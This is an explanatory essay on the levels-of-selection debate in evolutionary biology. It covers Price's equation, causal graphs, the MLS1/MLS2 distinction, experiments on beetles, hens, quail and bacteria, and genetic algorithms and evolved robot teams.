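Some biologists conclude that nobody needs to choose between the methods. Frank wrote in 1998, in a passage that Krupp quotes, that partitions are "simply notational conventions and tools of reasoning", and that choosing between them is partly a matter of taste. He considered much of the debate fruitless because each side mistakes its own way of dividing the total for the true one. The derivation of contextual analysis gives this view some support. It begins by substituting a regression into Price's covariance, so contextual analysis expands Price's original equation and is an alternative only to his division of the total into changes between and within groups.

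Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, describes kin selection theory as a kind of causal analysis, but adds that there is always more than one way to separate a total effect into component causes. *Price's equation made clear* goes further and argues that, because kin selection and group selection both follow from Price's equation, they are ways of thinking about one process, and the long debate between their supporters was largely about nothing.

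Okasha's objection that equivalent equations need not explain causes equally well applies here too. In an article for Oxford University Press (2015), he suggested that the controversy persists partly because biologists want causal explanations but describe evolution in mostly statistical equations. In *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of 94 studies, Martins and Nomura (2026) similarly hold that Price's between-group term can represent group selection in some populations but only partly does so in others, depending on the process that produced the data.

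Frank's view fits the two groups of ten, where the methods are used to answer slightly different questions about the same known causes. It does not fit the herds, where attributing 0.115 of the change to selection between herds is a factual mistake if it means that the herds affected their members. The number can still be used as a measure of how much the herds' outputs differed.

Dividing evolutionary change into shares is also difficult when causes interact. In *Multi-Level Selection in Biology* (2013), the physicist George Ellis proposes separating traits that help a buffalo whether or not it has a herd, such as strength, from traits that help only if there is a herd to join, such as readiness to join one. His equation for an individual's fitness multiplies this readiness by a property of the group. Suppose a buffalo leaves three calves if it is sociable and has a herd to join, and two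 otherwise. The third calf depends on both conditions, so although both made a difference, no fixed part of it can be credited to the buffalo's own trait or to the herd.

### Drawing the causes first

If records alone cannot show where selection acts, a biologist can state the causes first and choose the statistics afterwards. Okasha developed this approach in 2016 with diagrams called causal graphs, and Krupp extends it. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would directly change the second. To find the level of selection, the biologist looks for the arrow from the trait to fitness, meaning survival or reproduction. Selection acts on individuals if an individual's trait directly affects its own fitness, and on groups if a group's trait directly affects the group's fitness, in which case the members share the result.

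For the deer, an arrow runs from each animal's speed to its own number of offspring, so selection acts on individual deer. The graph for the plants has more arrows, because each plant's vigour also reduces its neighbours' success, but they all run between individual plants. Contextual analysis misleads here because vigorous neighbours both raise the patch's average vigour and take room from the other plants, so the average is correlated with a plant's success without causing it. Krupp therefore recommends controlling for the neighbours' traits instead of the group's average. For the alleles that cheat inside organisms of unequal fertility, the graph has arrows at both levels, and Krupp considers neither standard method suitable.

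In these three cases the approach removes the choice, because different graphs would imply different results for some experiment, such as making the division of gene copies fair. A biologist who drew the wrong graph could discover the error by running that experiment.

The case of the two groups of ten is more difficult. Krupp considers a similar case with pairs of individuals. Two cooperators get a payoff of 2 each, and two non-cooperators get nothing. In a mixed pair, the cooperator loses 1 and its partner gains 2. A pair of cooperators therefore has a much higher total payoff than any other pair, but Krupp holds that selection acts only on individuals, because each individual's behaviour directly affects its own fitness and its partner's. If altruists in the two groups of ten help their companions directly, then by this reasoning there is no group selection there either. Yet under both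 standard methods, the groups' contribution is larger than the whole rise in altruism.

Krupp's reason is that an average is only a number calculated from the members, and may not be able to cause anything. A graph should include a group trait only if the group has what Krupp, adapting Dawkins's term, calls a vehicle. A vehicle ties the members together so that they gain or lose fitness jointly along at least one causal path. Krupp compares it to a ship, where some sailors may do better than others during the voyage, but all depend in the same way on whether the ship gets home.

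Applying this criterion sometimes requires facts that the numbers don't include. Suppose the altruists spend their effort on a shared burrow. If a flood destroys the burrow, everyone in the group dies, and if it holds, everyone survives, so the group could count as a vehicle. If the altruists instead groom their companions one at a time, the group probably does not. The averages for the two groups could be the same either way, but a zoologist could tell which was true by watching the animals.

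One of Krupp's less clear examples of a vehicle is a yeast floc, a clump of cells that stick together under stress. The outer cells die and shield the inner ones, so the cells do not share one fate as people on a sinking ship do. Krupp requires only that the effects be equal on average, which would hold if each cell had the same chance of ending up inside. If the chances differ, whether the floc still counts as a vehicle is a matter of degree.

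Two causal graphs can be drawn from the same facts about the altruists. In one, arrows run from each altruist to each companion it grooms, and in the other, they run from the number of altruists in the group to the success of its members. Both graphs imply the same result whenever an organism changes its group or its behaviour. The number of altruists cannot change in any other way, so no experiment could show whether it belongs in the graph. Krupp's rule excludes it because the group is not a vehicle, while Sober and Wilson would include it because the group's composition affects its members.

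Group averages also cause technical problems. Anderson argues in *Limits of Causal Modeling* that the standard tools for causal graphs can lead to problems when philosophers apply them to multilevel selection, and that the field needs new kinds of graph and revised rules for reading them. Better graphs might prevent statistical mistakes, but they would not settle the dispute over levels in the case of the altruists who groom each other. People would still disagree about what to put in the graph, even though they expect the same result from every experiment.

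## When a group is a unit of selection in its own right

The altruists who groom each other make their companions more successful, but their groups break up after a generation without producing other groups. An ant colony produces other colonies when its young queens leave and found them. Some realists think selection acts on groups only when the groups themselves reproduce, as ant colonies do. They treat a group that only affects its members as part of the members' surroundings.

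### Counting individuals and counting groups

In 1988, the biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished two ways to measure a group's success in multilevel selection (MLS). In MLS1, a group's fitness is the number of individuals it contributes to the next generation. In MLS2, it is the number of groups it produces. Biologists use MLS1 to explain why some types of individual become more common, and MLS2 to explain why some types of group do.

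Suppose X and Y are colonies of 10 algal cells each. All the cells in X are sticky, and none in Y are. X grows to 60 cells and splits into two colonies of 30, while Y grows to 40 cells and splits into four colonies of 10.

| | Colony X (sticky) | Colony Y (not sticky) | Sticky share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells at the start | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Cells one generation later | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Colonies at the start | 1 | 1 | 50% |
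| Colonies one generation later | 2 | 4 | 33% |

Stickiness has become more common among cells and less common among colonies. X has the higher fitness in the MLS1 sense, and Y in the MLS2 sense.

The two measures cannot rank X and Y differently for long. If X's descendants kept multiplying their cells by six and their colonies by two, their colonies would triple in size every generation. After ten generations each would have 590,490 cells, while Y's would still have ten. If X's colonies instead stayed at 30 cells, Y's descendants would also lead in cells after one more generation, by 160 to 120. The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat makes the general point in *Supplementary Material for Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection* that a collective and its particles are the same material, so their fitnesses cannot diverge except under very unrealistic assumptions.

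### Boucher's argument from reproduction

In 2023, Boucher used the distinction between MLS1 and MLS2 to defend realism about all cases. Boucher starts from the premise that selection acts at a level if entities at that level differ in how many entities of their own kind they produce, these differences are heritable, and a trait at that level causes them. The herds of deer fail the last requirement. A fast herd might split into more herds than a slow one, but only because more of its deer survive. Boucher calls this sorting and treats it as selection on the deer.

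Organisms appear to meet the condition. An elephant has far more cells than a mouse but fewer young, so an animal's reproductive success is not a count of its cells. Sterelny made a similar point about ant and termite colonies, whose success varies independently of the success of the insects in them. Global pluralism holds that there is never a fact about the level at which selection acts, so it is false if selection does in fact act on organisms or colonies. Boucher also rejects local pluralism as unstable, and concludes that there is a fact about the level of selection in MLS1 cases too.

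According to Boucher, selection in MLS1 acts on the particles. One reason is that a group's fitness is only the total or average of its particles' fitness. The groups also do not reproduce, so they cannot pass on their traits to other groups. Finally, the same process can happen without any groups, as it does in a row of plants that help their neighbours.

The first step of this argument is open to question. A skin cell in a zebra has no descendants in the next generation of zebras, but Bourrat explains how selection among cells can still account for its traits. The skin cell helps its sister cells in the ovaries or testes to reproduce. Because these cells carry the same genes, *r* in Hamilton's rule is 1, so a trait that reduces the skin cell's reproduction can spread if it increases theirs by more. This account credits each cell with the gene copies it helps to pass on, rather than measuring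 the zebra's success by its number of cells. Sterelny, Kitcher and Waters likewise apply their genic accounts to organisms, even though organisms reproduce. To refute global pluralism, Boucher would need to show that all such accounts get the causes wrong, and the elephant's small number of young does not show that.

### Whether groups have to pass on their traits

Sober and Wilson are also realists, but they hold that MLS1 is real group selection and that describing it in terms of individuals is only a useful way to calculate the result. They can answer the objection about reproduction by saying, as they did in *Unto Others*, that the groups do reproduce in a broad sense. They could also say that a group's traits are heritable if the group resembles the individuals it produces, or, as Sober did in 1987, that only the individuals' traits need to be heritable.

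Whether the share of altruists is heritable in the two groups of ten depends on what counts as a group's offspring. Each group closely resembles the set of individuals it produces, whose share of altruists is less than three percentage points lower. But if all 280 offspring mix and form new groups at random, the new groups will average 52.9% altruists, and none will be the offspring of A or B in particular. Boucher thinks calling the first kind of resemblance "heritability" stretches the word too far.

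Boucher also says that requiring groups to reproduce may beg the question against Sober and Wilson, but defends the requirement on the grounds that everyone accepts it for species and that it follows from Lewontin's conditions. However, Lewontin's conditions are for evolution, and selection can occur without evolution. For example, if predators catch the slow deer in a herd, there is selection for speed, but the next generation will be no faster if the deer were slow only because of what they ate as fawns. So the lack of inheritance between groups is a good reason to doubt that MLS1 could build up complex group traits, but it doesn't show that selection never acted on the groups.

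Okasha takes a position between these. He regards MLS1 as a kind of selection on collectives, partly because it can explain features of groups, such as how cooperative they are. Boucher replies that sorting can also explain features of groups, and Okasha himself does not count sorting as selection on groups. But Okasha allows that pluralism may be right about MLS1, because we can describe the whole change in MLS1 either by levels or in terms of individuals alone. He thinks this is impossible in MLS2, because the evolving trait belongs to the group. This gives the local pluralist a rule for telling the cases apart, although the zebra's skin cells suggest that lower-level descriptions are available more often than the rule implies.

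### Large horses and small species

Boucher's condition requires a group-level trait to cause the group's success. The palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba held that, for selection among species, this trait must be emergent, meaning that it belongs to the species as a whole and is not just a sum or average of its members' traits. Lloyd argued that emergent fitness is enough, so the species' success must not reduce to the success of its members, but the trait that causes it may be an average of their traits.

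A hypothetical case about horses shows how the two views differ. Suppose horses in one species average 200 kg and those in another average 500 kg, and both species have the same number of horses. Within each species, larger horses leave more offspring, which over a long period raises the species' average weight by 20 kg. The large species remains a single species and ends up with 300,000 horses, while the small one splits into four species of 50,000 each.

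The average weight of a horse has risen from 350 kg to 400 kg, because large horses did better within each species and the larger-bodied species also left more horses. But the average across species, counting each species once, has fallen from 350 kg to (4 × 220 + 520)/5 = 280 kg. With species as the ancestors in Price's equation, differences in splitting contribute −90 kg to the change and selection within species contributes +20 kg.

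Average weight is not an emergent trait, but it could still cause a species to split, for example if small horses travel less and their populations lose contact as a result. The small species' success would not be a by-product of its members' success, because small horses leave fewer offspring than large ones. Even if each horse's short travels cause the split, explaining why most of the resulting species are small would require counting species rather than horses.

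Lloyd's view seems right if the question is which entities are interactors. Vrba's stricter requirement makes more sense if a unit of selection must also have adaptations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* list her among the writers who assumed this. Small body size would not count as an adaptation of the species, because a species does not have small members in order to split more often. Whether body size has ever driven selection among horse species is a separate, empirical question. Boucher finds the case coherent but does not base the argument for realism on it, because only a minority of biologists think that species selection is common.

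### Bourrat's functional units

A group can also be assigned the right kind of fitness without being a real entity. Lewontin's conditions and Price's equation apply to any set of entities that someone marks off, including the front and back halves of zebras. In *Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection* (2021), Bourrat argues that a unit of selection must meet Lewontin's conditions and also be a functional unit, his term for an interactor. The parts of a functional unit interact in a way that forms a bounded system.

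Bourrat's criterion has two parts. First, the collective must have a trait whose value differs from what we would get by measuring its particles separately and combining the results. Suppose three cells living alone tolerate 2, 3 and 4 units of an antibiotic, an average of 3. If the same cells tolerate an average of 9 when they live in a clump, they must affect each other, and Bourrat calls their tolerance non-aggregative. Second, collectives with the same composition must have the same trait value, a condition he calls compositional stability. If another clump of three such cells tolerated only 6, we would probably have drawn the collective's boundary in the wrong place, because something outside the clumps was affecting their tolerance.

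The row of plants shows why both parts are necessary. Suppose each plant produces 10 seeds, plus 2 for each helpful neighbour. A botanist marks off three plants, of which only the middle one is helpful. The three produce 34 seeds if the plants just outside the marks are unhelpful, and 38 if those plants are helpful. Both totals exceed the 30 seeds that the three would produce separately, so the plants interact. But their total also depends on the plants outside the marks, so the three are not a functional unit.

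The two groups of ten pass this test. If an altruist living alone still gave up two offspring and kept the one extra that it gives itself, it would have 9 offspring, while a selfish organism would have 10. The members of group A would then have 92 offspring in total if they lived separately. Together they have 164, as would any other group with eight altruists. Yet the groups' total output fails the additivity test of Wimsatt and Lloyd. Bourrat explains that the results differ because replacing one particle with another shows how a collective's output depends on its composition, whereas taking the particles out of the collective shows whether being in it matters at all.

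Bourrat and Boucher are both realists, but only Bourrat allows the groups of altruists to be units of selection. Bourrat treats reproduction as a further question, and reserves "unit of multiplication" for a unit whose multiplication is not just the result of its parts multiplying independently. He replaces MLS1 and MLS2 with MLS1\*, in which collectives multiply only as a by-product of their particles' multiplication, and MLS2\*, in which they multiply in their own right.

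His method can also detect changes that the others miss. Suppose the clump's tolerance of 9 consists of 3 that the cells would have alone and 6 that comes from their interaction. If these evolve to 1 and 8, the clump still tolerates 9. Bourrat would say that selection has shifted towards the collective, while contextual analysis, which measures cells only in their clumps, would show no change.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Bourrat expects too much of statistical tools such as contextual analysis, because scientists have to decide which groups to apply them to. It quotes Damuth and Heisler, who wrote that whether a possible unit is acting as a unit "is a problem for empirical investigation". It also suggests that Bourrat confuses being an interactor with having adaptations. The word "functional" makes this criticism understandable, but a biologist could apply both parts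 of the criterion without knowing whether any trait evolved for the group's good.

It can also be hard in practice to measure particles on their own. Biologists can take bees out of a swarm, but most cells in a human body cannot live normally outside it. Bourrat suggests comparing such cells with related free-living ones, as Richard Michod and his collaborators have done with algae. If a trait varies between environments outside the collective, researchers also have to decide which of those environments are normal, and Bourrat accepts that this decision is partly pragmatic. The choice could change the answer in closer cases, but it hardly matters for the altruists. Even if a solitary altruist lost no offspring to its altruism and had 10, group A's members would have only 100 in total when separated.

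A conventionalist could also accept Bourrat's whole criterion. The criterion is a factual test for whether a population contains bounded groups, so it rules out a multilevel description of the row of plants. But Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's translation also works for groups with real boundaries, so when a population passes the test, the group description is correct without the individual description being wrong.

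### How groups become individuals

Every multicellular organism descends from cells that lived on their own. Biologists call the change from separate individuals to parts of a larger one an evolutionary transition in individuality. Bourrat cites a list of six kinds, including the evolution of complex cells from simpler ones, multicellular organisms from single cells, and insect colonies from solitary insects. After a transition, the parts can usually reproduce only as parts of the whole.

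Okasha suggests that MLS1 and MLS2 are stages of this process. Cells that once lived independently begin to cooperate in groups, and a group's success is just the average success of its cells. Later the groups reproduce, but the number of offspring groups still depends on how well the cells do. In the final stage, groups have functions and a fitness of their own. If this is right, some disputed cases may be hard to classify because they fall between MLS1 and MLS2, in what Okasha calls "a sort of grey area".

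When a group's reproduction still depends on the success of its cells, Boucher classifies the process as sorting, and therefore as selection on cells. The change from sorting to group selection would be gradual, but Boucher thinks this makes some cases vague rather than a matter of convention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Okasha suggests that groups are less integrated than individuals partly by definition, because we call a sufficiently integrated group an organism. This helps explain why group selection can look unimpressive.

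Bourrat rejects the idea that a group's fitness becomes independent of its cells' fitness, for the reason colonies X and Y illustrated. In his account, any division of the cells into groups is arbitrary at first. Interactions between the cells then produce functional units, and later mutations let these units multiply in their own right. The environment may also separate cells into groups before they evolve boundaries of their own. For example, microbes might form separate mats around the stems of water reeds, and mats that grew well could spread to empty stems. Traits that helped the microbes live in such groups could then evolve, and might eventually hold the groups together without the reeds.

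### Learning networks and the problem of the first group

These accounts leave open what causes a transition. Selection on groups could explain why their parts work together, but before a transition there is no group for selection to act on. The traits that create the group must therefore evolve through selection on the parts, even if those traits later stop some of the parts from reproducing. Kin selection explains why relatives cooperate once they live together. Watson and colleagues argue in *Design for an Individual* (2022) that kin selection does not explain how organisms came to live with their relatives, or why unrelated parts joined together, as they did when bacteria became components of complex cells.

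Watson and colleagues also argue that Bourrat's non-aggregative traits are too weak to explain a transition. Suppose a trait gives a cell one extra offspring when alone and three when living with others. The group makes the trait spread faster, but selection would have favoured it anyway. A group can change which trait selection favours only if a trait helps the cell in some company and harms it in other company.

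Division of labour has this structure. Suppose two cells live as a pair and do well only if one swims and the other stores food. Each cell does better by taking the role its partner doesn't, so neither role is best in every pair. The two groups of ten don't meet this standard, because an extra altruist always adds 8 to its group's offspring and has one fewer itself than if it were selfish.

Computer scientists know the pattern as "exclusive or", a function whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A simple artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. No choice of weights lets it compute this function. Two zeros must give 0, so the threshold cannot be below zero. Each weight alone must exceed the threshold, so that a single 1 gives 1. But then the two weights together also exceed it, and two ones wrongly give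 1. A network with an intermediate layer can compute the function, using one neuron that detects when only the first input is 1 and another that detects when only the second is. Watson and colleagues use this example to explain precisely how a whole can be more than the sum of its parts.

The sickle-cell gene has the same structure, since whether the A or S allele does better depends on which allele it is paired with. Sterelny and Kitcher treated the paired allele as part of the environment, and the pairs of cells could be described the same way. So if a pair is "more than the sum of the parts" in this sense, it cannot be described by giving each role one fixed effect, but it can still be described in terms of each cell and its surroundings.

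Division of labour also creates a problem of inheritance. If genes fixed each cell's role, a colony that grew from one swimmer would contain only swimmers. A colony that grew from several cells could contain both types, but the type that divided faster would take over. One solution is that all the cells can have the same genes and adjust their roles to their neighbours, as cells in an animal body do. Alternatively, the parts can remain different but reproduce together, as chromosomes do when a cell divides.

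Selection can then favour a rule such as "take the role your partner has not taken", even though it does not consistently favour either role. In 2016, Tudge and colleagues showed in a model that natural selection can produce this flexibility in pairs. Watson and colleagues propose that the same could happen in larger groups without any selection on whole groups. They compare this with a learning rule that strengthens the connection between two neurons when both are active. The rule uses only information about those two neurons, with no score for the network's overall output, but it can organise a network to complete a stored pattern from a fragment.

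The comparison does not yet solve the problem. The learning rule strengthens a connection whether or not either neuron benefits, but a cell's tendency to respond to its neighbours evolves through selection only if cells with that tendency leave more descendants. The model of pairs also assumes that the two partners have identical genes, so it starts with some of the group structure that a transition has to produce. Watson and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that nobody has yet shown the same result for larger networks when selection acts only on the parts.

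## Experiments in which the level of selection is set by hand

Biologists who study wild populations have to infer the level of selection from records of survival and reproduction, and the standard ways of dividing up those records can mislead them. In an artificial selection experiment, the experimenter decides which animals or groups reproduce. Bashey and Lively (2009) point out that the experimenter then defines a group's fitness instead of estimating it, and can measure whether the population evolves in response. If breeding from the best groups gives a different result from breeding from the best individuals, experimenters can at least manipulate the level of selection.

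### Beetles in vials

In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976; described more fully in 1977), Wade selected whole populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* by their size. Each population started as 16 adults in a vial of flour, and Wade counted the adults after 37 days. In one series of 48 vials, he divided the largest population into as many new groups of 16 as it could supply, then the next largest, until he had filled 48 new vials. In another series, he started with the smallest population and worked upwards. In a control series, each population founded one new population, so selection could act only among the beetles within each vial.

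*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, the vials Wade had selected for large populations averaged 178 beetles and those he had selected for small populations averaged 20. The control populations fell from over 200 adults to about 50 in the first five rounds, so selection for large populations mostly prevented a decline.

The decline probably occurred because flour beetles eat each other's eggs and pupae. A cannibal gets food and removes competitors, so selection inside a vial can favour cannibalism even though it reduces the vial's population. Founding every vial with only 16 beetles also causes inbreeding, which may have lowered the numbers further. But Wade founded the vials in both selected series in the same way, so inbreeding alone is unlikely to explain the ninefold difference between them.

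A vial's fitness here was the number of new vials it founded, which makes this a case of MLS2. A population of 178 could supply 11 groups of 16, while one of 20 could supply only one group. It would be a mistake to infer that a large population was an adaptation of the vial, and this is the most common mistake about interactors according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Lewontin had expected selection among populations to be weak and had found almost no direct evidence for it. Charles Goodnight, a former student of Wade's, later reviewed the laboratory experiments. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* reports that he concluded selection between groups had been effective in all of them. The experiments are good evidence that groups can respond to selection, but weak evidence about how often they do so in nature. Wade's beetles lived in small groups,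 could not migrate between vials, and moved to new vials only with others from the same parent population. Theorists expect group selection to work best under these conditions.

### Hens in cages

Hens that share a cage often peck each other, sometimes to death, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an attempt to solve this problem by breeding. Starting with a line of White Leghorns in 1982, Muir housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, and most of the improvement in survival came by the third.

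Average survival over a year rose from 169 to 348 days, and the number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. The daily laying rate among living hens also rose, from 52 to 68 eggs per hundred hens. Most of the gain in eggs came from better survival, which alone would have raised the total to about 181 eggs per hen, compared with about 115 from the higher laying rate alone.

For comparison, Muir kept a line of unselected hens in single cages, where 9.1% died in the sixth generation. The selected hens thus survived in shared cages about as well as unselected hens did alone. This control cannot show how unselected hens would have done in shared cages in that generation, or what would have happened if Muir had bred from the best individuals.

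A popular account of the experiment, Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), an interview with Muir by David Sloan Wilson, includes that comparison. It describes a parallel line bred from the most productive hen in each cage of nine. The resulting birds were so aggressive that only three hens in one cage were still alive. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, also report that individual selection from the same stock made survival worse. But Muir says in the interview that poultry breeders could not tell which hen in a shared cage had laid an egg, so it is unclear how anyone could have picked the best layer. The improvement in the group-selected line seems better documented than its contrast with the individually selected line.

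The quail experiment has a cleaner comparison. Muir and his colleagues selected two lines for weight at 43 days, using the same statistical estimate of each bird's value as a parent, based on its own record and those of its relatives. Birds in both lines lived 16 to a cage and ate the same feed. In one line, all the birds in a cage had the same father (kin cages), and in the other, no two did (mixed cages). Over 17 rounds of selection, weight rose by an average of 1.30 grams per round in the kin cages and 0.13 grams in the mixed cages. Mortality was 6.6% in the kin cages and 8.5% in the mixed cages.

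In both lines, the breeders ranked and chose individual birds, and varied only which birds shared a cage. They call the selection in kin cages multilevel because a bird's estimated value there included information about its group's performance. A breeder can therefore change the level of selection, in their sense, without choosing whole cages.

### How effects on companions become heritable

Suppose a gene makes a hen lay ten more eggs a year but makes each of her eight companions lay two fewer. If a breeder selects the best individual layers from many cages, the gene will spread. Once all nine hens in a cage have it, each gains ten eggs from her own copy and loses sixteen because of her companions' copies, so each lays six fewer than before. A breeder who compares whole cages would select against the gene.

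Geneticists call the effect of one animal's genes on another animal's trait an indirect genetic effect. For the quail, we can write a bird's weight as

```
weight of bird i = Dᵢ + sum of Sⱼ for its 15 cage-mates + other influences
```

D is the effect of a bird's genes on its own weight, and S is their effect on the weight of each of its 15 cage-mates. The bird's total contribution to the weight of the flock is D + 15S. Selection can raise the average weight only by favouring birds with a high total, which includes their effects on the weights of other birds.

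In Muir and colleagues' estimates, D has a variance of 24.6, S has a variance of only 1.04, and the covariance between them is −1.2. The negative sign means that birds with genes for fast growth tended to hold back their companions. The variance of the total contribution is

```
Var(D + 15S) = 24.6 + 2 × 15 × (−1.2) + 15² × 1.04 = 222.6
```

This is about nine times the variance of the direct effects, because each bird's small effect on a companion is repeated across all 15. It also exceeds the variance in the birds' weights when cage-mates are unrelated, which is 24.6 + 15 × 1.04 + 124.5 = 164.7, where 124.5 is the residual variance. This helps explain Muir's report that the realised heritability of the hens' group performance at first exceeded 1. That is impossible in textbook theory, where heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that is due to the animals' own genes, and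 an animal's effects on others are left out.

We can also calculate how well a bird's own weight reveals its total contribution. When cage-mates are unrelated, the covariance between the two is

```
24.6 + 15 × (−1.2) = 6.6
```

Almost three quarters of the direct effect is lost because heavier birds tend to be worse companions. If the cage-mates are half-siblings, their relatedness is one quarter, and the covariance becomes

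```
6.6 + ¼ × [15 × (−1.2) + 15² × 1.04] = 60.6
```

When birds live with kin, a bird whose genes harm its companions is likely to be harmed by them in the same way, so its own weight partly reflects the harm it does. The covariance is about nine times as large as before, and the observed response was ten times as large. These figures match only roughly, because the breeders also used relatives' records, but they show why living with kin increases the response so much.

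Selecting whole cages can also work when the birds in a cage are not kin, because the cage's total includes both what each bird gains and the losses it causes the others. But each bird's contribution is then mixed with those of many unrelated birds, and Muir says in the interview that group selection on randomly formed groups "does not work very well".

### Bacteria that reproduce through their cheats

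In the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, wrinkly mutants produce a glue that holds them together in a mat on the surface of a broth. The mat gives them access to oxygen, but making the glue slows their growth, and smooth mutants soon appear that benefit from the mat without making any glue. As these cheats multiply, the mat weakens and eventually collapses.

*Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a mat could reproduce through its cheats. In the "cheat-embracing" regime, each mat had six days to grow and produce smooth cells. The researchers transferred only the smooth cells to fresh broth and gave them three days to produce new wrinkly mutants. They then used one wrinkly colony to found the next mat. A line of descent went extinct if its mat collapsed or it failed to produce the cells needed for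 the next stage. In a trial with 120 lines, all were extinct by the sixth generation.

For the main experiment, the researchers divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. Whenever a line failed, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, usually from the same population, so that successful lines could multiply. They ran a "cheat-purging" regime in the same way, except that they transferred only wrinkly cells. Selection among lines was therefore part of both regimes. After ten generations the results were:

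| Change from the ancestors | Smooth cells transferred | Wrinkly cells transferred |
|---|---|---|
| New mats left by a line, relative to a marked competitor | More | More |
| Number of cells in a mat after six days | Fewer | More |
| Ability of wrinkly cells to produce smooth ones | Higher | Lower |

When only wrinkly cells passed to the next mat, lines did better because their cells grew better. Hammerschmidt and colleagues treat this as a by-product of selection on cells, like the success of Williams's herd of fast deer. When smooth cells had to pass to the next mat, lines did better by switching between cell types earlier and more reliably, while their mats contained fewer cells. The evidence that these lines improved (P = 0.039) is weaker than the evidence that their cell numbers fell (P = 0.0027).

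In the most successful line, a mutation in the gene *mutS* made copying errors more frequent, especially in a run of seven identical DNA letters in another gene, *wspR*. An extra letter in the run switched off the wrinkly form, and losing that letter switched it back on. When the researchers restored the normal *mutS*, the line switched more slowly and less reliably. The switch arose in only one line, but that line's descendants took over all eight places in its population.

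Hammerschmidt and colleagues conclude that the fitness of lines had become "decoupled" from the fitness of cells. Bourrat's argument about collectives and their particles suggests a more modest reading. The researchers measured cell fitness by counting the cells in a mat after six days, but a line has to survive repeated nine-day cycles. A cell type that grows less in six days but switches reliably can have more descendants after several cycles. So the experiment shows that short-term growth and long-term success can diverge, but not that a line can prosper for long while its cells do not.

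In a follow-up, *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues let cells from different lines compete during dispersal. This favoured cell growth at the expense of traits that helped groups. Experimenters can therefore set up selection among groups and still end up improving cells, depending on how the groups reproduce.

### Choosing the unit in an algorithm

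A genetic algorithm is a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the better ones. Its designer must specify what the program scores and what it copies. Usually both are whole solutions, but designers have also used parts of solutions and groups of whole solutions.

*Variational methods for Learning Multilevel Genetic Algorithms using the Kantorovich Monad* (Warrell, Alesiani and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that picks a level at random at each step, with probabilities the designer can set, and lets the entities at that level reproduce. A group's fitness is the sum of its members' fitnesses plus κ times a bonus for how similar they are. Suppose one type of individual has a fitness of 1 and another has 0.8, and the two types are as different as the program allows. With κ = 1, a pair of the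 weaker type scores 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.6, while a mixed pair scores 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.3. Reproduction by pairs then favours the pair of weaker individuals, but reproduction within the mixed pair favours the stronger individual. With κ = 0, the mixed pair scores higher, 1.8 to 1.6, and the conflict disappears. Warrell and colleagues prove that without the bonus, average fitness is never expected to fall at any level, but that above some value of κ it is expected to fall in some populations.

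From the late 1970s, designers of learning classifier systems had to choose the level of selection. These systems control behaviour with rules such as "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right". In the Pittsburgh approach, each member of the population is a complete set of rules, and the program scores and copies whole sets. In the Michigan approach, which John Holland developed, each member is a single rule, and all the rules together control the behaviour.

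The Pittsburgh approach avoids competition between rules that need each other, but it is hard to tell from a set's score which of its rules were useful. The Michigan approach has to divide the credit between rules. Holland's method passed part of the "strength" of each rule that acted to the rules that had acted just before it, so that a reward at the end gradually reached the earlier rules that had led to it. Rules could also compete for the same reward, and a rule that mattered only in rare situations could die out even though the whole system needed it.

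David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen combined the two levels in SANE, a method for evolving neural networks that they published in full in 1996. SANE keeps a population of single neurons, each with its own connections and weights. It repeatedly draws neurons at random, joins them into a network and scores the network on a task. A neuron's fitness is the average score of the networks it took part in. SANE then breeds from the best neurons rather than from the best networks.

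A neuron that does one job well has an advantage as long as few others do the same job. If its copies become too common, networks will contain too many of them and score badly, which lowers the copies' fitness. This keeps different specialists in the population. On the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, SANE found good solutions about twice as fast as GENITOR, a method that evolved whole networks. This shows that selecting parts can work well when their scores come from many different wholes, but the comparison does not isolate the unit of selection because the two methods also represent networks differently.

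Markus Waibel, Laurent Keller and Dario Floreano varied the level of selection more systematically in 2009, using simulated robots that collected objects. In one task, a robot could move each object alone. In another, the objects were too heavy for a single robot. A third task required altruism, because robots that helped to move large objects had less time to earn rewards for themselves. The robots in a team had either identical or different controllers. For each kind of team, the researchers selected either the best individual robots or the best teams, which gave four conditions for each task.

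No condition was best for every task. Selecting individuals from mixed teams worked well when robots could work alone, because it tested many controllers at once and gave each its own score. Teams of identical robots did better when the task required cooperation, especially when helping lowered the helper's own score. Selecting the best robot or the best team makes little difference in such teams, because every robot has the same controller. As with the quail, the effect of scoring individuals depended on which companions they had.

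In a related experiment from 2007, Floreano, Keller and two colleagues evolved robots that could produce light while searching for food. Communication about the location of food evolved readily when the robots in a colony were genetically similar or when selection acted on colonies. When the researchers selected individuals from colonies of unrelated robots, deceptive signals evolved and the colonies performed worse.

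AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, evolves computer programs with the help of language models. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores the results. The system prompts a language model to modify programs using examples from a database of earlier programs and their scores, then runs each new version and stores it if it is good enough. The program is therefore the unit that succeeds or fails and also the unit that the system copies. Individual lines of code get no score of their own. The language model supplies the variation and does not change during the run, and its suggestions are far less random than mutations.

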